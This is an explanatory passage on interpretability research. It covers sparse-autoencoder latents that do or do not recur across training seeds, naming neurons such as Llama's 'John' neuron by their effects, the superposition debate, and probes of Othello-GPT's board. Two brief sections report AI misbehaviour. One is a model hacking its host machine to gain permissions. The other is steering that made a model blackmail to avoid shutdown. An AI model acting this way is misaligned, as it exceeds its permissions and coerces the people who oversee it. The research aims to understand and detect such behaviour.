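All eight have length 1, so each cosine similarity is a dot product:

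| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.28 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| A4 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here that pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, A3 with B3 and A4 with B4, for a total of 2.96. (Pairing A2 with B4, A3 with B2 and A4 with B3 gives the same total.) At a threshold of 0.7, only A1 has a match, so the runs share 25% of their latents, even though the average similarity of the pairs is 0.74.

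The three unmatched latents in each run point in different directions but still span the same three-dimensional space in the model's activations. If negative coefficients are allowed, any combination of A2, A3 and A4 can also be written as a combination of B2, B3 and B4.

Paulo and Belrose paired the two runs' latents by their encoder rows as well as their decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

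Shared latents had better labels on average, but some unshared ones had good labels too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments of longer words. An accurate label therefore doesn't guarantee that the next run will contain the latent. The missing match also doesn't show that the model doesn't represent such citations, since the other run might spread the same information over several latents.

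### Larger dictionaries: finer units or different ones

The number of latents in an autoencoder also affects which ones it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller units). They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

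Transferring a latent from the larger autoencoder to the smaller one should improve the reconstruction if the latent adds something the smaller one lacked, and worsen it if the latent duplicates information that would then be counted twice. Similarity between decoder columns predicted fairly well which would happen. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the 768-latent one, and adding all of these reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder had no latent close to it. Most of the other latents were similar to existing ones but often more specific. The small dictionary was therefore incomplete, and larger dictionaries contain both more specific latents and different ones.

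To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 latents. This second autoencoder rebuilt each column from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The column for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces whose labels included science, famous people, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

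That is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, as in Smith's example of coloured shapes. It is less clear that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from these pieces. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the columns, and the unexplained part could include whatever is specific to Einstein. A direction for Einstein can also lie close to "science" and "German" because some of the same words are likely to come next in text about him.

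Leask and colleagues found more agreement between autoencoders of the same size, where 94% of latents had a close match. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this is because those autoencoders were smaller and used ReLU with the ordinary sparsity penalty. They also found that this kind of autoencoder was more consistent than TopK. Leask and colleagues used a looser matching criterion too, which compared only decoder columns and let several latents match the same one. The share of latents that recur depends on how the autoencoders are trained and how their latents are matched.

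### What the recurring latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing in a new run. The estimate was at least 95% for about half of the latents and at most 5% for about a tenth. This seed dependence would matter less if the latents that change were unimportant.

Seed-dependent latents typically had labels for fragments, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, while recurring latents had labels such as reflexive pronouns or phrases that indicate purpose. The researchers ablated random latents from each group, taking four times as many seed-dependent ones to make up for their lower activity. Ablating the recurring ones still harmed the model's predictions far more. But the seed-dependent latents weren't just noise, because, like A2, A3 and A4 in the example, they lay in a space that other runs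 also found.

The same procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2 produced very few recurring latents, although their labels could still score well. Recurrence therefore showed a difference between the trained and untrained networks that label scores did not. Latents for single tokens don't recur, even though every run sees the same tokens. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these autoencoders had 16,384 latents, so each run may have kept a different selection of tokens.

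Recurring latents usually matter most, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found an exception when it ranked latents by how much ablating them harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The cause was a single direction that accounts for 97% of the layer's variance. TopK doesn't penalise large values, so it doesn't select among the many ways of building this direction.

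Suppose that the activation is (10, 0, 0). One run might rebuild it as

6.25 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6, 0)

and another as

6.25 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, 0, −0.6).

Both are exact, but no latent in one run has a similarity above 0.64 to any latent in the other. Ablating the first latent of the first run leaves (5, −3.75, 0). This halves the original activation's first entry and also changes its second from zero to −3.75. In four models, the paper found that errors of this second kind reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from ablating the top 50.

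A latent can therefore have a large ablation effect because of how the autoencoder divided up a direction, without corresponding to a working part of the language model. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explained only part of the failure to recur.

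### Attempts to get the same dictionary every time

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between runs should be a standard requirement and is achievable. Otherwise researchers have to label every new dictionary from scratch and can't replicate a finding about a latent unless they have the original autoencoder. They report an average matched similarity of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average can be high even when many pairs fall just short of the threshold, as the four-latent example shows.

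They also rely on a mathematical guarantee. Two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their columns, if three conditions hold: both rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, both use at most k latents at a time, and no two different combinations of k latents give the same result. On artificial data with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, TopK reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true directions. Real autoencoders don't rebuild activations exactly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

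Training on more data increases the share of latents that match between autoencoders, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and single-latent probing were already close to the full-data results at 5 million tokens, so good performance on these tests is very weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same latents.

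Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer seed-dependent latents. ReLU autoencoders had almost no seed-dependent latents even without this procedure, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders.

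However, a latent can be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so two autoencoders could learn identical latents for words starting with S that both fail to activate on "short".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that there are real units to find. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atoms" from a fixed list, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations of atoms richly enough. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer units active at once, and that one with fewer units in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active.

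Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word shortens descriptions until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better over a wide range of scenes. Under further assumptions about the data, the theory predicts that small dictionaries will find the most common atoms and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones.

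Peng and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had matches in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity.

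They also found general latents that disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, the one for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it was active on only 24%, because a separate "ab" latent had taken over most of the cases. In the largest dictionaries, a good general "a" latent returned. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues attribute to dictionary size may come from allowing too few latents to be active.

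These results make it harder to dismiss latents as accidents of training, at least for embedding models. But about 30% of the directions did not persist, and models that generate text may be organised differently. Persistence also doesn't show where a latent comes from. Some texts are about music whichever network processes them, so a "Music" latent could persist across dictionaries without revealing much about how the network computes.

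### Whether a latent comes from the text, the dictionary or the model

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are best seen as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". On this view, one model can have several good decompositions. Leask and colleagues found that the best dictionary size for picking out a concept with one latent varied between datasets, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

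Some concepts seem to be decomposable in more than one way. For instance, GPT-2's activations for weekday names form a cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can represent such a shape with a small group of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover one stretch. For the weekdays, that could mean two or three latents that together encode position around the cycle, or seven latents, one for each day. Both could describe the activations accurately, and neither has to match how the model itself represents the week.

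Some choices of units still reflect more than convenience. If a later neuron responds to blue squares but not to blue circles or red squares, then "blue square" describes something the model computes, even if no dictionary has a latent for it. Finding a "blue square" latent isn't enough to show that the model has such a neuron.

Researchers can learn where a latent comes from by changing one part of the setup at a time. The "papers" latent appeared in a network with random weights, so it reflects the text and the way tokens enter the network. The Supreme Court latent was missing from a run in which only the seed had changed, so it is specific to one dictionary. The citations are still in the text, though, and the model may well represent them. A latent that recurs across seeds but has no counterpart in a random network is the best candidate for something the model learned.

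A latent that recurs across seeds is still only a candidate for a property the model has, because recurrence tells us about the activations, not about how later layers use them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes ablating the matched latents from two runs and reporting how many pairs change the output in the same way, as well as how many have similar directions. It tests this stricter comparison on a vision model. Neurons don't depend on an autoencoder's seed, so everyone who studies a given model finds the same ones.

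## A neuron that adds the word John, named by its input or by its effect

Everyone who studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, finds the same neuron at position 2760 of layer 28, but they may name it differently. Shone and Dunlap found that this neuron adds "John" for two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, published earlier in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), doesn't mention John. For that paper, a second language model described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from passages that activate it.

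Passages about password crackers and passages about the Gospels have little in common except the next word, "John", which a labeller misses by reading only up to the active token. Cammarata had the same problem with a neuron for the Titanic. The next word was often "boat", but the labelling tool had used only the words before it, so the neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions. A neuron can therefore have an input name, for the text that activates it, and an effect name, for what it adds to the output.

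### What a neuron adds

In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron computes two dot products with the incoming activation h and multiplies them:

value = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by its value and adds the result to the residual stream.

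Suppose u · h is −2. If g · h is 3, the gate is open and the value is 2.86 × (−2), or about −5.7. If g · h is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the value is about 0.3. Neuron 2760's gate is open only when its value is negative, so in practice it adds a negative multiple of w. Anyone who named it by reading w would get the effect backwards. For this reason, researchers often treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and call each a pole.

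*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron's vector is fixed, and the text determines how strongly the neuron adds it and with which sign.

### Reading the vector with the Jacobian lens

In this model, w is a list of 4,096 numbers. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which words w promotes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

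A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the model's final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The rates differ between texts, so the researchers average the tables over many token positions, which gives one matrix J per layer. The readout of a vector v is then

scores = U · norm(J v)

where norm is the model's own final rescaling step and U is the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token.

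For example, in a model with two numbers per activation and no rescaling, if −w is (1, 2) and the rows of J are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), then J(−w) is (2, 2). If the row of U for "John" is (0.7, 0.7) and the row for "Tuesday" is (0.7, −0.7), "John" scores 2.8 and "Tuesday" scores 0. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies U directly, so it misses whatever the later layers do with the vector.

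The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example: when a British speaker is discussing the Napoleonic Wars, "enemy" makes "France" more likely, although the two words have no general connection. But the average can be poor. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy rates, and an improved version, the J++ lens, works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give bad readouts. Even a clean readout describes only what a vector tends to promote across many texts, so ablation is needed to test whether neuron 2760 contributed to a particular answer.

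### Three old objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap revisited three reasons researchers had stopped studying neurons: a neuron is often active on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

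They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's vector could have been the sum of a "John" vector and a "Tuesday" vector, in which case the neuron would have promoted both words every time. The figure is compatible with the older observations because it measures what neurons add to the output, not which inputs activate them. Neuron 2760, for example, is mixed when classified by its inputs, even though its output adds a single concept. Endlessly many inputs could activate a neuron, but it has only one output vector, with two signs, so its output has less room for a mixture.

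They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it is reasonable to compare effect names for neurons in different layers.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. No single neuron contains the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel. The name "the John neuron" is therefore misleading if "the" suggests that the model has only one way to produce the word.

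### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further than Shone and Dunlap, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. These neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier that he had studied with Chris Olah. In 2019 they found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Storing three properties in two neurons, as in the example of superposition near the start, is useful only if something later picks out one of them. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure this explanation needs.

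Another well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape found in both.

His most persuasive evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the model size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron because they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. "Easy to interpret" is still a person's judgement, but this experiment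 could have contradicted him.

To explain the remaining mixtures, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These patterns are linked by how the neuron developed, but they share no property that a short label could name.

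Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He says the new numbers depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for instance, activates more weakly on stories about other voyages and steam engines.

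Other researchers quoted in the news article about his essay are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, neurons were a worse basis for explanation than principal components. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, lacks the later improvements, but then his claim would cover only networks that have them.

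Evidence about whether neurons are polysemantic doesn't settle whether a model uses superposition, because either can occur without the other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In one, features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. Superposition can also exist in one part of a model whose neurons are all clean. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, by the count in the online catalogue *Neuron Persona Library*, and they all add their vectors to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 vectors in that space can be at right angles to one another. Unless most of the neurons duplicate or combine one another's directions, the residual stream has to represent many overlapping things. The Golden Gate Bridge latent came from a residual stream, so clean neurons wouldn't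 by themselves remove the reason for training that autoencoder.

### How many neurons a model needs

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with latents on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers chose a small set of neurons or latents, replaced everything outside it with average values, and measured how much of the preference remained. If the preference for "have" is 4 points in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the chosen set left intact, the set has a faithfulness of 0.95. They also ablated only the chosen set, which should destroy the preference. A set of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

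Neurons had looked much worse than latents in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had compared latents with the entries of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own values instead and needed about 100 times fewer units. A more accurate method of estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap with latents.

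They suggest that neurons do better because the model applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. If the function is ReLU and two neurons receive (1, −1), the output is (1, 0). Described along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same input is (0, −1.41), and ReLU gives (0, 0). The choice of axes changes the result, so the neurons' own axes are part of how the model computes. The residual stream has no comparable step that singles out its individual entries.

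Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few small MLPs called experts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models.

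inneratom-ai raises two problems with the original figure as well. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Whether this applies to the Goodfire model is unknown, since its routing depends much less on what the token is.

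Sparsity makes explanations shorter, but an explanation with 286,000 neurons for one token is still too long to read. Sparsity also doesn't show that any neuron's name is accurate.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues test the names more directly. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison was easy because the alternative was random text. If the accuracy is 95% for both kinds of passage and a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 100, only about 16% of the passages the model picks out will strongly activate it.

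Two other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's value at each token where the neuron is strongly active. Replacing the ablated neuron with these simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This checks the description against the neuron's role in the language model as well as against the text. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised known passages would be unlikely to produce such text.

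Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are polysemantic. They find that most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme values, roughly the top and bottom 3%, but Oikarinen and Weng (2024) had found that a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs. If that also held in these language models, descriptions of strong activations would miss most of what neurons do.

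The collection of text may matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network should be judged on unfamiliar material, such as gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and random puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. The tests with newly written text partly answer this objection, but they look for inputs that fit a description. Anyone using a neuron to catch dangerous behaviour would also need to know about strange inputs that activate it but don't fit the description.

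### A part of the model still needs an accurate name

One problem with latents is that we have to argue that they exist. Neurons don't have this problem, because deleting one, such as neuron 2760, removes a step from the language model's own computation.

But showing that neuron 2760 exists does not establish that the model has a "John neuron", which also requires evidence about John. The effect name has an advantage over most of the labels discussed so far because "this neuron adds John" is already a sentence about a part of the model. Turning it into "the model has a neuron for adding John" therefore keeps the subject, as Peirce's step requires. Like "dormitive virtue", the name identifies something by what it produces, but here researchers can also inspect the vector that produces the effect.

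"Adds the word *John*" is still a better name for the neuron than "represents John", which suggests a person. The John of the password cracker and the John of the Gospel share a spelling, and the neuron isn't known to track anything else they have in common.

A neuron can also be named for an effect that hardly ever occurs. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model the same question each time: who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it identified itself as a smallpox virus, but calling this "the smallpox neuron" would name it for one reply to one question. The pushes were large, starting at 1.25 times the length of a typical activation. The site warns that a neuron may act differently on other prompts, and about a third of replies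 under strong pushes changed when only the grouping of the computations changed.

Neurons are already useful when they are named more carefully. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

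### When suppressing "security risk" made a model more aggressive

A correct input name can lead researchers to expect the wrong effect. Anthropic studied cases where its model Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Sparse-autoencoder latents labelled as security risks and unsafe code patterns were active in these cases. Astral Codex Ten, citing the model's system card, reports that when Anthropic tried suppressing these latents, the model became more aggressive.

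Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that the model was using these latents to recognise an action as a risk and avoid it. The labels could then be entirely correct about the input. The mistake would be to assume that latents active during bad behaviour must cause it, and that suppressing them would make the model safer. Suppressing the latents may also have disturbed the model more generally, which researchers could check by suppressing unrelated latents by a similar amount.

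### What later layers do with a latent

If a name based on a latent's inputs can't predict its effects, its connections to later layers might. In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the computation of MLPs. Both latents were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. They were also active on text about green, and the logit lens gave green-related words for both. But inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, and inhibiting the other had no effect.

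The two latents differ in which later latents they promote or suppress. The one that changed the answer was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to latents for the codes that web pages use for colours, which suggested testing it on a question about those codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

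To rank the connections, the researchers weighted each by how often its two latents are active together, so connections the model rarely uses count for less. They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group using different information. A score of 0 means it always put the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

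| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus logit-lens words | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the activating text, Opus did little better than chance. The researchers had picked latents that looked alike, so this doesn't show that activating text is usually this uninformative. Connections helped, but with five candidates, a score of 0.355 still means the right one ranked between second and third on average.

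The same method picked out one of several latents related to desperation. Anthropic tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Most were connected to later latents about discussing desperation, and steering with them had no effect. One was connected to latents about acting on desperation, and steering with it made the model resort to blackmail. An auditor with only the label "desperation" would have had no reason to choose that latent over the others.

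## The board position inside a network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, the position of the discs determines which moves are legal. Researchers can therefore alter what a network's activations indicate about one square and work out in advance which moves the network should now predict. Nobody can list in advance the outputs that a latent labelled "desperation" ought to produce. This makes Othello a good place to look for a well-supported use claim, meaning a claim that a model represents something and that its later computation uses it.

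### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves determines the position, but because a disc can change colour several times, its current colour has to be worked out from the moves.

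In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C5", covering every square except the four in the centre that hold discs from the start. The network received no rules and no pictures of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. A copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%, which shows that the network hadn't simply memorised games.

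To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. They used linear probes and also two-layer probes, which are small neural networks themselves. These were the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Othello-GPT | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
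| Trained on about 110,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

### What a probe can do by itself

The 1.7% is impressive, but a two-layer probe might work out the board from traces of the moves in the activations, even if Othello-GPT had never done so. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

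| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real task, but the two-layer probe does nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its score of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

This control relies on words that recur, but most Othello positions after the opening never recur. *Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts it to networks that track a changing state, by giving each sequence the labels of a different sequence. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate. For Othello, the untrained network serves as a similar control. Its activations also contain traces of the moves, but the two-layer probe still got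 about a quarter of the squares wrong, so it evidently couldn't compute the board without the network's training.

High selectivity does not show how easy the property was to predict from the input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) slightly overstates the evidence when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". If nouns usually follow "the", a probe could correctly label many nouns using activations that record only the previous word.

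### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor accuracy of linear probes that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were at most 75.0% accurate when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but reached 99.6% when classifying them as mine, yours or empty.

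The 75% is about what a probe would score if it recognised empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest. With 53% of squares empty and half of the other 47% guessed correctly, it would score 76.5%.

A small example shows how a linear probe can fail on one pair of labels and succeed on the other. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, t, is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The second, m, is 1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

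| Turn | Owner of the disc | (t, m) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | (1, 1) | black |
| Black | yours | (1, −1) | white |
| White | mine | (−1, 1) | white |
| White | yours | (−1, −1) | black |

The direction (0, 1) separates mine from yours perfectly. But the two black cases lie at opposite corners of a square, as do the two white ones, and no straight line separates one pair from the other. A two-layer probe can do it by computing

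ReLU(t + m − 1) + ReLU(−t − m − 1)

which is 1 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones.

There is no logical reason to prefer either pair of words, because each is equally easy to define from the other. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and it is "mine" if it is black on Black's turn or white on White's. The preference for "mine" and "yours" comes from how this network arranges its activations, which supports the view that some properties are more natural than others for a given system, regardless of what people find natural. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" and add that "mine" and "yours" make sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players.

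They also point out that whether a representation is linear can depend on how we describe what it represents. Suppose a network computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only against a direction for the particular property tested.

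The label "mine" also has a drawback, since it suggests that Othello-GPT is playing on one side, when it predicts the moves of both players. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) instead uses "current" and "opponent", which describe the same probe without implying that the network owns any discs.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. One of Nanda and colleagues' baselines can serve as a floor. It always predicts the most common state of each square at that point in the game, with 61.8% accuracy. The best black-or-white probe covers about 35% of the distance from this floor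 to the ceiling, and the best mine-or-yours probe covers about 99%. A predictor that also used the players' moves would probably set a higher floor.

### Changing the board to change the moves

Suppose square A1 is empty, B1 holds one of the opponent's discs, and C1 holds a disc belonging to the player to move. A1 is then a legal move, because a disc there would trap the one on B1. If B1 held one of the player's own discs instead, there would be nothing to trap on that line, and A1 would be legal only if a disc there trapped something on another line.

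Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network by adjusting its activations in small steps until the two-layer probe classified one square differently, then letting the network continue. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an inclusion and once as an omission, so 0.12 corresponds to about one wrong move per 17 positions.

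A second set of 1,000 positions could never arise in a legal game. On these, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is harder to explain by memorization, since no sequence in the training data leads to these positions, yet the network predicted the moves that would be legal on them.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Changing a disc's owner reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The vectors came from probes trained only to read the board, so their training did not ensure that adding the vectors would produce the right moves.

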